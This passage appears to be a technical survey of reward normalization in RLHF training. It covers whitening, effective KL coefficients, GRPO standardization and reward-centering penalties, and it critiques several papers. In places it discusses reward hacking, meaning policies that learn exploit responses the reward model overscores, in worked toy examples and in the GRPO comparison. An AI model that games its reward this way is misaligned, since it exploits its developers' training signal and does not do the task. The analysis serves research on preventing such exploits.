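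Published values of β are easier to compare when rewards are whitened. The KL penalty for a policy 10 nats from its reference is 0.3 to 1 standard deviation of reward with the summarization settings of Ziegler's group, and 0.05 to 0.1 with those of *Llama 2*. Part of that difference is probably due to length, because chat answers tend to be longer than summaries and KL adds up over tokens. Meta's team also stopped training after 200 to 400 iterations, based on tests with held-out prompts, and this early stopping may have restrained the policy more than the small penalty did.

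Rescaling can also discard useful information about the reward model's confidence. In a well-calibrated model, the spread of the scores reflects how reliably the model can tell which responses people prefer. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, a response one standard deviation above another has only a 55% chance of being preferred, and such weak evidence arguably should not change the policy much. Whitening multiplies these scores by 5, so they affect the policy as strongly as scores from a model for which a gap of one standard deviation means a 92% chance. The strength of this objection depends on calibration, and a team that doesn't trust its reward model's confidence loses little by discarding it.

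### When one standard deviation misleads

A few extreme scores can dominate the standard deviation. Suppose 99% of the reference policy's samples have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other 1% are broken outputs that score −20. The overall standard deviation is then 2.2, so β = 0.05 on the whitened scores is equivalent to 0.11 on the raw scores, compared with 0.05 without the broken samples. The policy may soon stop producing such outputs, but whitening will still divide by 2.2. Removing the broken samples before computing the standard deviation, or scaling by the interquartile range instead, would avoid this.

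On the summarization data, the tails of the score distribution look mild. In the models Huang's group trained, the lowest scores were about 4.1 to 4.6 standard deviations below the mean and the highest were about 3.6 to 3.7 above it. A normal distribution produces extremes around 4 standard deviations from the mean in samples of tens of thousands.

Skew causes a different problem, because two score distributions with the same mean and standard deviation can allow the policy very different gains in reward. Suppose 90% of the reference policy's responses score 0.33 and 10% score −3. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, and the policy can gain at most 0.33 points, by never producing the low-scoring responses. If instead 90% score −0.33 and 10% score 3, the mean and standard deviation are the same, but the policy can gain 3 points by producing only the high-scoring responses. Those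 gains require a KL divergence of 0.1 and 2.3 nats respectively. Whitening changes neither set of scores, since both already have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a team could not tell from those two statistics that its old β now controls a different tradeoff.

In the most awkward case, whitening makes the strength of the KL penalty depend on the prompt offsets. Two reward models can predict the same preference for every pair of responses to the same prompt, so that their raw scores lead to the same optimal policy. Suppose that in both models, the scores for any one prompt have a standard deviation of 1. The first model gives every prompt the same average score, while the second model's averages vary from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 3. Over the whole calibration set, the standard deviations are then 1 and √(1 + 9), or about 3.2. After whitening, β = 0.05 acts like 0.05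 for the first model and 0.16 for the second, a KL penalty about three times as strong.

Engineers can fix this by measuring the spread of scores within prompts. They sample several responses to each prompt, subtract the prompt's mean score from each response's score, and compute the standard deviation of what remains. This doesn't work with human demonstrations if there is only one per prompt.

Accounts of these recipes do not always distinguish a global mean from a per-prompt one. *Direct Preference Optimization* says earlier work normalized rewards to an expected value of zero "for all x" to lower their variance. Taken literally, this would require a separate constant for each prompt, but the recipes above subtract the same constant for every prompt, which leaves the variance of the scores unchanged. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) cites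 Ziegler's group for normalization but computes the mean and variance from each training batch, so they change as the policy does.

Even a standard deviation measured within prompts is pooled over prompts whose spreads may differ a lot. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 on half the prompts and 4 on the other half, the pooled value is 2.85, and whitening changes the two standard deviations to 0.18 and 1.40. The KL penalty is still eight times as heavy on the first half, relative to what the policy can gain. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which is about image generators, avoids this by tracking a separate mean and standard deviation for each prompt. However, if a prompt's scores are close together because all the responses are about equally good, dividing by their small standard deviation can amplify noise.

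### Outliers stay outliers

Whitening subtracts the same mean from every score and divides by the same standard deviation, so it preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. In the three-response example from the previous section, the reference probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the scores were 0, 2 and 6, and the response with a score of 6 was a hack. The mean over the reference policy is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 1.83, so the whitened scores are −0.65, 0.44 and 2.62. The gap between the hack and the second response is still twice the gap between the second and the first. At β = 1, the optimal policy for the raw scores produces the hack more than 90% of the time. The optimal policy for the whitened scores produces it 64% of the time, the same as for the raw scores at β = 1.83.

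Whitening gives that protection only when the raw standard deviation is above 1. If the reward model had scored the same responses 0, 0.2 and 0.6, the optimal policy for the raw scores at β = 1 would produce the hack 16% of the time. Whitening would stretch the scores to the same −0.65, 0.44 and 2.62 and raise that to 64%.

*Llama 2* credits the KL penalty, not whitening, with reducing reward hacking. The whitening statistics also come from responses that existed before training, so they don't reflect exploits the policy discovers later. If the policy finds a text that the reward model scores 10 standard deviations above the mean, its whitened reward is 10. At β = 0.05, that would offset the penalty for a KL divergence of 200 nats, whereas the two summarization runs that drifted off had reached only about 50 and 85 nats.

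## Normalizing rewards while training runs

Statistics fixed before training describe the policy as it was at the start. During training, the policy's average score usually rises, and the spread of its scores can grow or shrink. Many implementations therefore keep recomputing the mean and standard deviation. This keeps the rewards in roughly the same range, but the changing divisor can also change the objective, depending on where the code subtracts the KL penalty.

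In the simplest versions, the score r at training step t becomes (r − μ_t)/s_t. Per-batch whitening computes μ_t and s_t from the current batch of responses. Running normalization keeps a record across batches, such as

μ_t = (1 − α) · μ_{t−1} + α · (mean score of the current batch),

with a matching rule for the variance. A small α makes the record change slowly.

Batch statistics are noisy. If scores follow a bell curve, the standard deviation estimated from n scores is typically off by about 1/√(2n) of its true value, which is 6% for 128 responses and 25% for 8. Running statistics that weight all past scores equally are much steadier, but their standard deviation also includes changes in the mean score as the policy improves. Suppose the scores in every batch have a standard deviation of 1, while their mean is 0 during the first half of training and 4 during the second. At the end, the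 running mean is 2 and the running standard deviation is √(1 + 4), or about 2.2, compared with 1 within each batch.

### Before or after the KL penalty

Code can divide the score alone, or it can first subtract the KL penalty and then divide the result. Write ℓ for the log-ratio of a response, log(π/π_ref), and leave the means aside. The two orders give

- score only: r/s − β · ℓ
- penalty already inside: (r − β · ℓ)/s

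In the first version, the effective KL coefficient is βs, as with a fixed divisor, but it changes whenever s does. In the second, the division scales the reward score and the KL penalty equally, so the optimal policy is the same for every s.

In the earlier three-response example, the reference probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the scores are 0, 2 and 6, and the top-scoring response is a hack. Suppose β = 1 and the measured s falls from 2 to 0.5 during training.

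| s | Effective KL coefficient, score only | Hack's share at the optimum | Effective KL coefficient, penalty inside | Hack's share at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 58.7% | 1 | 93.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 93.5% | 1 | 93.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 99.9% | 1 | 93.5% |

With a more typical β of 0.05, the effective coefficient would fall from 0.1 to 0.025, making the KL penalty four times weaker even though the configured β is unchanged.

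The spread often falls because the policy settles on fewer kinds of responses. If the code normalizes only the score, this can become a feedback loop because a smaller s weakens the penalty, and a weaker penalty lets the policy concentrate further. In the example with β = 0.5, the reference policy's standard deviation of 1.83 gives an effective KL coefficient of 0.92. At the optimum for that coefficient, the standard deviation is 0.92, so the effective coefficient drops to 0.46, and one round later to 0.05. The policy eventually produces only the hack. With β = 1, the same procedure settles at an effective coefficient of about 2.6, where the hack's share is 45%.

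The effect should be weaker in real runs, because the policy doesn't reach each optimum before the statistics change. Each batch also covers many prompts with different average scores, which keeps the overall standard deviation well above zero.

The same reasoning gives the effective KL coefficient for the other common variants.

| What the code normalizes | Source of the standard deviation | Where the KL penalty enters | Effective KL coefficient |
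|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Batch or running record | Afterward | βs, drifts over time |
| Token rewards in PPO | Tokens in a minibatch | Already inside | β, with a side effect on length |
| Advantages in PPO | Tokens in a minibatch | Already inside | β |
| Score, in GRPO | Responses to one prompt | Separate loss term | βs(x), differs by prompt |
| Score minus the prompt's mean | Whole batch | Separate loss term | βs, drifts over time |
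| Score minus the KL penalty, with no critic | Whole batch | Already inside | β |

### Normalizing and then clipping

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* tested moving statistics in PPO with a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model. One method, called reward scaling, divides each reward by the standard deviation of a rolling sum of rewards and subtracts nothing. Training followed much the same course with and without it. Another method normalizes the score and then clips it:

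clip((r − μ)/s, −δ, δ),

so anything above δ counts as δ and anything below −δ counts as −δ.

With a tight clip of δ = 0.3, 76% of responses land on one of the two limits if the scores follow a bell curve, so the reward mostly indicates whether a response beat the average. Runs with larger values of δ changed the policy more and reached higher rewards late in training, but according to the paper, higher rewards didn't mean better results in human evaluation. The runs at δ = 0.3 looked stable for a while, but their training metrics kept climbing, and the paper says they too would probably have collapsed into fixed patterns eventually. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 kept training stable for longer.

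PPO-max, the recipe the paper recommends, normalizes and clips the score with historical statistics and then adds the KL penalty, so its effective KL coefficient changes with the recorded standard deviation. Because clipped rewards can differ by at most 2δ, the optimal policy's KL divergence from its reference can't exceed 2δ/β, however extreme the reward model's outliers are. For δ = 0.3 and β = 0.05, that limit is 12 nats. Normalization without clipping has no such limit, and running standardization failed in one of the head-to-head tests covered later.

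When the recorded statistics update slowly, clipping can also slow the policy's improvement. In the earlier example, the recorded mean was 2, the recorded standard deviation was 2.2, and the current scores averaged 4. At δ = 0.3, the upper limit corresponds to a raw score of about 2.7. Roughly 91% of the policy's responses exceed it and receive the same reward, so for most samples only the KL penalty still distinguishes one response from another.

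### Whitening token rewards and advantages

PPO code often whitens the rewards of individual tokens instead of the score of the whole response. OpenAI's 2019 code includes this as an optional step for each minibatch, and Huang and colleagues reproduce the function. The token rewards already include the KL penalties at that point.

The function subtracts the mean m from each value and divides by the standard deviation s. For rewards, PPO then adds m back. Huang's group doesn't explain why, but the likely reason is that removing the mean would influence response length. Subtracting m from every token's reward changes the total for a response of T tokens by −mT, which penalizes longer responses if m is positive and favors them if m is negative.

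Suppose responses average 50 tokens, their scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and the KL penalties are negligible. The mean token reward is then 2/50 = 0.04. Subtracting this mean from every token's reward would lower a response's total reward by 0.4 points for every ten extra tokens, which is large relative to the scores' standard deviation.

Adding the mean back doesn't fully remove this charge. For a token reward v, the function returns

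(v − m)/s + m = v/s − m · (1/s − 1).

Scale-only whitening subtracts the mean m, divides by s, and then adds m back without dividing it by s. This adds a constant offset to every token's reward unless s = 1 or m = 0. Most token rewards are close to zero, so s is small. In the example, s is about 0.4, and ten extra tokens still incur a penalty equivalent to 0.24 points of raw score, or 60% of the original penalty. Dividing by s without subtracting anything would remove the penalty entirely.

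This may explain a result from Huang's group, which trained summarization policies with and without reward whitening and used GPT-3.5 to compare their summaries with human-written ones. Whitening lowered the win rate and made the summaries shorter. Among summaries of similar length, policies trained with and without whitening did about equally well. Win rates generally rose with length in this project, either because GPT-3.5 is biased toward long summaries or because longer ones are better, so the shorter summaries could account for the lower win rate.

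A leftover penalty on each token would push in that direction once the average reward is positive, as long as the code doesn't apply the same penalty to the padding after a response ends. The division is a less likely cause, because the rewards already include the KL penalties when they are divided, and the code later whitens the advantages, which cancels most of the effect of rescaling on the policy. Scale can still affect how the critic learns, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

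For advantages, the function removes the mean and doesn't restore it. This is safer because an advantage directly weights the update for one token and doesn't add to the return of earlier tokens. If the current policy generated the data, adding a constant to every advantage doesn't change the average update, so it doesn't penalize length. Reusing old data weakens this guarantee. Bai, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regularized Score Centering* that a reward baseline can shift the policy when an older policy generated the responses and the algorithm doesn't fully reweight them. PPO takes several passes over each batch and clips its weights, so the constant may matter a little there too.

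In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) note that the developers of the open-source training library TRL whiten advantages in their PPO code and claim that this is important. The paper's algorithm has no equivalent step, and in small experiments it achieved about the same tradeoff between reward and KL divergence as PPO. This is only weak evidence that PPO doesn't need whitening, because the algorithms also differ in other ways.

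Whitening the advantages can't undo an earlier change to the effective KL coefficient. If the code divides the score by 2 and then subtracts the KL penalty, the advantages combine both, and dividing them by another number doesn't change the relative weight of the score and the penalty.

### Standardizing within a group

GRPO gives the i-th of its several responses to a prompt the advantage

A_i = (r_i − group mean)/(group standard deviation + ε),

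where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every token in the response gets this same advantage.

Replacing every score r_i in a group by a·r_i + b, where a > 0, turns the group mean into a · mean + b and multiplies the standard deviation by a. Subtracting the mean cancels b and dividing by the standard deviation cancels a, so the advantages are unchanged apart from the negligible effect of ε. This holds even if a and b differ from prompt to prompt. The shifts and gains of the previous section therefore have no effect in GRPO. Halving the scores doesn't strengthen the KL penalty, because the group's standard deviation halves too. Engineers who want a different balance between reward and KL penalty have to change β or apply a nonlinear function to the scores.

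Standardization also makes small differences between scores look as important as large ones.

| | Raw scores | Advantages | Predicted preference for best over worst | Effective KL coefficient at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1.00, 1.01, 1.02, 1.03 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | 50.7% | 0.0006 |
| Prompt 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | 95% | 0.056 |

The reward model scores the responses to the first prompt almost equally, and their ranking may be pure noise, but GRPO pushes the policy as hard on that prompt as on the second. The KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, so its effective coefficient relative to the raw score is β times the group's standard deviation. One point of raw score therefore offsets the penalty for a hundred times as much drift from the reference policy on the first prompt as on the second.

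Dividing each prompt's scores by their own standard deviation is defensible if you don't trust the reward model's scale to mean the same thing on different prompts. A legal question might get compressed scores for reasons unrelated to how much its answers differ in quality. Per-prompt division puts all prompts on the same scale, which a single global divisor can't do. But like global whitening, it discards information about the reward model's confidence, and it does so separately for each prompt.

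Standardizing rewards within a group can amplify noise to the size of a normal signal, but the resulting advantages are bounded. When all the responses get similar rewards, the numerator shrinks along with the denominator, and no standardized advantage in a group of N responses can exceed √(N − 1), which is 1.7 for four responses and 2.6 for eight. Critics sometimes overstate the problem. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), for example, write in *REINFORCE++* that the advantage explodes in such groups.

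The same cap applies to reward hacks. If one response in a group of eight scores 100 and the rest score 0, its advantage is 2.6, exactly as if it had scored 1. The size of the outlier no longer matters, but the policy still learns to produce that response.

### Whether to divide at all

Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant, subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The argument for this is that the division gives extra weight to groups in which most answers get the same reward. Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, as is common in training on math problems. If one answer in a group of eight is right, GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65 and gives each of the others −0.38. If four are right, the advantages are 1 and −1. Measured by the sum of the absolute advantages, the first group has 66% as much weight as the second, compared with 44% without the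 division.

Dividing by the standard deviation shifts weight toward problems that the policy almost always or almost never solves. If a fraction p of the answers in a large group is right, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), and dividing by it changes the training target for each problem from p to 2 · arcsin(√p). That function is steepest near 0 and 1, so raising a success rate from 98% to 99% counts for about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%.

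Dropping the division also makes the effective KL coefficient equal to β on every prompt. But the reward model's scale then matters again, so a team that changes reward models has to whiten the scores or retune β.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, tested division by the standard deviation on Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each batch had 128 math problems with 8 answers per problem. On easy problems, almost all the answers were soon correct, the standard deviation of the rewards fell sharply, and removing the division made training more stable and effective. On hard problems, the standard deviation stayed fairly high and the division made little difference.

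In that comparison, the divisor was the standard deviation of the whole batch, which can produce much larger advantages than that of a small group. If 99% of the answers in a batch are right, a wrong one has an advantage of about −10. The result is therefore evidence against dividing by a very small number, but not specifically against dividing within groups.

Others keep the division but compute the standard deviation from more data. REINFORCE++ has two versions. The basic version can work with a single response per prompt. It subtracts the KL penalty from the score and then whitens the result over the whole batch, which leaves β intact. The other version subtracts each group's mean, divides by the batch standard deviation and puts the KL penalty in a separate loss, so the penalty's effective coefficient is the same for all prompts but varies from batch to batch.

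Hu's group prove that GRPO's advantage is a biased estimate, because a response's own reward enters the standard deviation that divides it. If true advantages have a standard deviation of 1, then by their formula the expected variance in a group of four is 0.56 when one response is exactly average and 2.25 when that response is 3 above average. The outlier therefore roughly doubles the standard deviation it is divided by. In a batch of 1,024, the same outlier changes the variance by less than 1%. Shrinking outliers isn't obviously a fault when the reward model has exploitable errors, but the amount of shrinkage depends on group size in a way nobody chose deliberately.

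The measurements mostly favor dividing by the batch standard deviation. Liu et al. kept the group mean and compared the group and batch standard deviations as divisors. The batch version did clearly better at both model sizes, which they attribute to smaller updates. This explanation can't hold throughout training. A group of eight with both right and wrong answers has a standard deviation between 0.33 and 0.5, while the batch standard deviation exceeds 0.33 only if overall accuracy is between 12.5% and 87.5%. Outside that range, dividing by the batch value makes the updates larger for at least some of these groups.

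Hu's group tested the group-mean version on math problems that a 7-billion-parameter model could solve with Python tools. It averaged 24.1% across five benchmarks, against 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO, though GRPO was slightly ahead on one of the five. To test for overfitting, they also trained on only 30 competition problems. GRPO reached 95% on those problems but almost never solved a problem from the next year's competition, even with 16 attempts. REINFORCE++ reached 71% on the training problems and 40% on the new ones with 16 attempts, but only 2.5% with one. Training on 30 problems is an extreme case. The method also changes the mean as well as the divisor, so the division may not explain the whole difference.

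Hu's group cite three later projects as third-party validation. One is the study by Liu's group, which Hu co-authored. Hu's group describe another as a much larger experiment that found batch normalization only slightly better.

The order of operations may explain why they recommend rewards of −1 and 1 over 0 and 1 for basic REINFORCE++ but say that the group-mean version works with either. Switching from 0 and 1 to −1 and 1 doubles the spread and shifts the mean. Whitening removes the shift in both versions. The basic version adds the KL penalty before whitening, so doubling the spread halves the effective KL coefficient. The group-mean version adds the penalty after whitening has cancelled the doubling, so the switch has no effect.

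All of these results use right-or-wrong rewards. Hu's group ran one comparison with a reward model they had trained on about 700,000 human preference pairs. On a chat benchmark, REINFORCE++ scored 46.7 and GRPO 46.8, with average lengths of 832 and 860 tokens. GRPO's reward rose faster and its KL divergence grew much more, which they interpret as reward hacking. But the benchmark scores are nearly equal, and the two methods put the KL penalty in different places. With the same β, GRPO's effective KL coefficient is smaller on every prompt where the group's standard deviation is below 1, so one would expect a larger KL divergence there even if the normalization had no other effect. Separating the two effects would take a comparison at matched KL divergence, like the one Wang, Nagpal and colleagues made for transformed rewards.

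## Setting the zero point for each prompt

Global whitening doesn't remove the arbitrary offset in each prompt's scores, but GRPO does when it subtracts the group mean. Engineers using PPO can remove the offsets by training the reward model to center each prompt's scores on zero, or by subtracting the score of a reference response during reinforcement learning. Some of the published gains from these two methods are large, which is surprising because shifting a prompt's scores doesn't change the optimal policy.

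### A penalty on the sum of two scores

Eisenstein and colleagues needed a common zero point to take medians across reward models. Suppose three reward models score two responses to one prompt.

| | Score for y₁ | Score for y₂ | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 11 | 10 | y₁ |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | y₂ |
| Model C | −9 | −10 | y₁ |
| Median | 0 | 1 | y₂ |
| Minimum | −9 | −10 | y₁ |
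| Mean | 0.67 | 0.33 | y₁ |

Two of the three models score y₁ higher than y₂, but the median score is higher for y₂. The median is model B's score for both responses because B's offset lies between the other two. The minimum is always C's score because C's offset is the lowest. The offsets don't change which response has the higher mean, because they add the same constant to both means. If each model's two scores averaged zero, every score would be 0.5 or −0.5, and the median would be higher for y₁.

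To get scores like that, Eisenstein's group add a term to the reward model's training loss:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) + λ · (r_chosen + r_rejected)²,

where λ is a small positive weight. Their paper prints the term with a plus sign in an objective that training maximizes. Read literally, that would reward ever larger sums, so the term has to be a subtracted penalty, as their description of it as pulling the sum toward zero confirms. Reward models that learn from ratings of single texts, such as toxicity labels, don't need the penalty because the ratings already fix the zero point.

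If s is the sum of the two scores and d is the chosen score minus the rejected score, the loss is −log σ(d) + λs². For a single pair, the model can change s without changing d, so the best s is zero and the best d is the same as it would be without the penalty. The chosen response then gets d/2 and the rejected one gets −d/2.

With λ = 0.01, a pair whose scores average 0.5 has a sum of 1 and a penalty of 0.01. A pair whose scores average 5 has a sum of 10 and a penalty of 1, which is more than the loss of 0.69 for giving each response a 50% chance of being preferred. This weight therefore removes large offsets but hardly affects small ones.

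### Penalizing each score shrinks the gaps

*Safe RLHF* (2023), which trained separate models for helpfulness and harmfulness, uses a penalty that looks similar but penalizes the square of each score. For a pair, adding up the two squares gives

λ · (r_chosen² + r_rejected²) = λ · (s² + d²)/2.

This also pulls s to zero, but it makes wide gaps expensive. If labelers always judge a pair the same way, the loss without a penalty keeps falling as d grows. With λ = 0.005, it is smallest where σ(−d) = 0.005 · d, which is at d ≈ 3.9. (Code that averages the two squares instead of adding them halves the penalty, and d then stops at about 4.5.)

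| Share of labelers who prefer the better response | Best gap with no penalty, or with λs² | Best gap with λ(s² + d²)/2, λ = 0.005 | Increase in the effective KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1.00 | 0.98 | 3% |
| 88% | 2.00 | 1.91 | 5% |
| 98% | 4.00 | 3.33 | 20% |
| 100% | No limit | 3.9 | – |

A smaller spread raises the effective KL coefficient, so if a team adds this penalty and keeps its old β, the policy stays closer to the reference model. Wide gaps shrink by a larger fraction than narrow ones, so no single change in β can exactly undo the effect. The penalty works partly like a mild nonlinear transform built into the reward model during training. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* also restrains d rather than s, and proves that the gap that minimizes its loss is finite even when all the labels agree.

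The sum penalty leaves gaps alone only if each response appears in a single pair. With three responses to one prompt and a comparison between each two of them, all three sums can be zero only if all three scores are zero, so the penalty now works against the gaps. For n responses whose scores average zero, adding up the penalty over all pairs gives

λ · (n − 2)/n · (sum of all the squared gaps).

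For two responses this is zero. For four it is λd²/2 per pair, which equals the squared-score penalty for the same gap on an isolated pair. Several popular preference datasets have four or more responses per prompt, so the sum penalty may shrink the spread too. Measuring the spread before and after adding the penalty would show whether β needs to change.

### What happens to reward models with the penalty

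Several training frameworks include the penalty. In Hugging Face's TRL library, it is optional and off by default, and the documentation page *Reward Modeling* recommends a weight of 0.01. The page presents the penalty as an alternative to subtracting the model's average score. The two aren't equivalent, because subtracting the average removes one global constant, while the penalty acts on every pair. The documentation for Swift, another training framework, gives a loss with the same term, and EasyDeL has a setting for it.

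The clearest test of the penalty's effect on accuracy found no benefit. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, trained reward models for responses to text and images, using a 7-billion-parameter model and about 200,000 preference pairs. Accuracy generally declined as they raised λ from 0 to 0.1. They left the penalty out of their final model, which they trained on 2.8 million pairs.

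This result is expected if the penalty works as intended. The benchmarks compare responses to the same prompt, so an offset shared by those responses doesn't affect their ranking. Removing it therefore can't raise accuracy directly, while the extra term can interfere with learning to rank. At λ = 0.1, two scores that average 1 incur a penalty of 0.4, which is more than the loss of 0.31 on a correctly ordered pair with a gap of 1. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare policies trained with and without the penalty, so we can't tell from their test whether smaller offsets help reinforcement learning.

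Di, Han and colleagues (2026) report a more favorable result in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, but from a weaker comparison. They trained a 4-billion-parameter reward model to judge solutions to math problems, using the same sum penalty in what they call a center-regularized Bradley-Terry loss. The model ranked 98.9% of 14,181 pairs correctly. On a separate set of paired solutions it reached 81%, compared with 73% for GPT-4.1 and 48% for the model they had started from. The improvement they credit to this loss could come entirely from ordinary reward training, because the starting model had had none and they report no version trained with the ordinary loss.

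The zero point does matter in Di and colleagues' method, because they clipped the scores to between −3.5 and 3.5 and rounded them to one of eleven levels. They wanted to train a policy to write wrong solutions that look right, so they rewarded wrong answers that had high reward-model scores. In one example, a correct solution scores 3.21, a plausible wrong one 3.34 and an obviously wrong one −3.13. Adding 3 to every score on that problem would clip the first two to the same value and move the obviously wrong solution near the middle of the range.

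### Centering a whole batch

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, apply the idea to a whole batch of comparisons instead of each pair. Their penalty is λ times the square of the average of all chosen and rejected scores in the batch. With one pair in the batch, this equals λs²/4, which is the earlier penalty at a quarter of the weight. With more pairs it is much looser, because a high midpoint on one prompt can cancel a low one on another.

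If batches are random samples, the expected penalty is

λ · [(overall mean)² + (variance of the pairs' midpoints)/(number of pairs per batch)].

With 128 pairs in a batch, the penalty is 128 times weaker on differences between prompts than on the overall mean, so it mostly fixes one global constant and only weakly constrains the prompt offsets.

Hong's group expects this to help by limiting extreme scores. A reward model computes a score by taking the dot product of the network's last hidden state and a weight vector. The group found that the weight vector's length stays close to 1 during training, so the gaps between chosen and rejected scores grow because the hidden states of the two responses move apart. The group argues that hidden states whose lengths vary too much cause overfitting, and that the penalty pushes back on each score in proportion to its size.

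The penalty as Hong's group defines it doesn't do that. Its gradient is the same for every score in the batch, equal to the batch average divided by the number of pairs. A batch with scores of 20, −20, 1 and −1 averages zero, so it incurs no penalty and the gradient on the two outliers is also zero. The group did measure less varied hidden-state lengths with the penalty, but their derivation doesn't explain this.

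Hong and colleagues nonetheless got better results than those in *BaseReward*. They trained reward models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 51,200 comparisons labeled by a separate "gold" reward model. They tested agreement with the gold model on new prompts, on responses from language models not used to create the training data, and on both at once. They report that the penalty consistently made the reward models more robust. On a hard public benchmark, it raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model by more than 5%. A policy trained against that model wrote responses 40% shorter and had a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark.

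These runs used the reinforcement learning algorithm RLOO, which scores each response relative to the average of other responses to the same prompt. This cancels the prompt offset exactly, so a better zero point can't have directly improved the policy. The benefit must come from a change in how the reward model ranks or spaces responses. If the penalty also narrowed the spread of scores, a higher effective KL coefficient may have contributed to the shorter responses. The penalty may well be a useful regularizer for the network, but the evidence doesn't show that centering itself helps.

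### Zero doesn't mean acceptable

The penalty can't turn scores into absolute grades, with positive scores for good responses and negative ones for bad. In the first section's example, a reward model scored two recipes at 5 and 4 and two legal answers at −3 and −4. Centering turns both pairs into 0.5 and −0.5. The better legal answer then scores higher than the worse recipe, even if both recipes are excellent and both legal answers would lose the case.

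The penalty teaches the model roughly where the average training response to a prompt lies. For fixed gaps between the scores, the penalty is smallest when the scores of those responses average zero. A score of 0.5 then means half a point better than the average response to that prompt in the dataset. If one prompt's responses came from a strong model and another's from a weak one, the same score represents a different quality for each prompt. For prompts that weren't in the training data, the network has to estimate the average from the prompt's text.

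Math is an easier case because Di's group built each pair from one correct and one incorrect solution, so the midpoint always falls between right and wrong. This choice of pairs, not the penalty, gives zero a similar meaning across problems.

Even a zero point without absolute meaning helps with global whitening, because the prompt offsets then inflate the standard deviation less.

### Subtracting a reference score

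The second method leaves the reward model as it is. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, measure the zero point for each prompt with responses from the policy's own starting model. Before PPO begins, they

1. sample k responses to each training prompt from the supervised fine-tuned model,
2. score them with the reward model, and
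3. store the average as that prompt's reference score.

During PPO, the contrastive reward is the raw score minus the prompt's stored average. These averages are computed once, in advance, so they don't slow down the training loop.

If the starting model's recipes average 4.5 and its legal answers average −3.5, a new recipe scoring 5.5 and a new legal answer scoring −2.5 both get a reward of 1, because each is one point above the starting model's average for that prompt. Unlike the midpoint of a training pair, this average describes the policy's own starting level, and it is available for prompts that have no human comparisons.

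Shen and colleagues tested the method on 7-billion-parameter Llama models with five reference responses per prompt. GPT-4 judged the results on roughly 100 prompts per task, and human annotators decided the cases where its verdict was a tie or changed with the order of the responses. Against ordinary PPO, the contrastive version's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 18 percentage points on harmlessness, 28 on summarization and 6 on a further safety dataset. For helpfulness, the paper gives a lead of 23 points in one place and 18.5 in another. The win, tie and loss rates behind the 23 are identical to those for a different comparison, on summaries, so 18.5 is probably correct. With about 100 prompts, the standard error of that lead is around 9 points.

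Other evaluations are less consistent. UltraRM, an independent reward model, rated the contrastive version above PPO in 54% of cases on dialogue, 74% on summaries and 52% on the safety data. A second one, PairRM, did so in about 76% of cases on all three. PairRM also rated the contrastive version above PPO more often than above the starting model, which suggests that PPO had made the model worse by PairRM's standard. UltraRM, however, gave PPO higher average scores than the starting model.

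With Mistral-7B as the base, the contrastive version and PPO scored almost the same on the chat benchmark MT-Bench, at 6.90 and 6.88. On a set of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving dangerous answers, attacks succeeded on average 4% of the time against the contrastive version and 12% of the time against PPO.

### Where the gains could come from

These results are hard to reconcile with the theory, since the reference score is a constant for each prompt. They also fit poorly with the experiment by Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, in which centering alone made no difference.

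Shen's group offer a theorem to explain the benefit. When the reward is 0 or 1, the average contrastive reward is a product of several factors, one of which shrinks as the reward model makes more mistakes. They conclude that the subtraction reduces the influence of prompts where the reward model is unreliable.

The formula fails in a simple case. Suppose the reward model is perfect and training hasn't begun, so the policy and the starting model are identical, and both answer correctly 90% of the time. The average contrastive reward has to be zero, but the formula gives 0.14. The proof assumes that the new response and the reference get the same score equally often whether the new response is right or wrong. Here, they get the same score 90% of the time when the new response is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong.

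A more likely explanation is that the method isn't a pure shift. Shen's group found that dividing rewards by a running standard deviation slowed learning, because the standard deviation kept rising, so they dropped the division. They then worried that the smaller contrastive rewards would act like a lower learning rate. To compensate, they multiplied the contrastive reward by

(running mean of the raw scores)/(running mean of the contrastive rewards).

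This factor doesn't multiply the KL penalty, so the effective KL coefficient is β divided by the factor. The factor depends on how far the policy has improved and on the arbitrary zero point of the raw scores.

| Policy's average gain over the reference | Factor if reference scores average 3 | Factor if reference scores average 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 27 |
| 1 | 4 | 14 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

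With a gain of 1 and reference scores that average 3, the paper's β of 0.05 acts like 0.0125. Adding 10 to every raw score should make no difference, but it lowers the effective β to about 0.0036 because the constant that the subtraction removed comes back in the multiplier. The first updates are the most extreme, because the policy hasn't yet improved on its reference and the denominator is close to zero. If the raw scores average below zero, the multiplier turns negative once the policy does better than its reference, and training would then favor worse responses. The paper mentions no safeguard against either problem, although the code may well have one.

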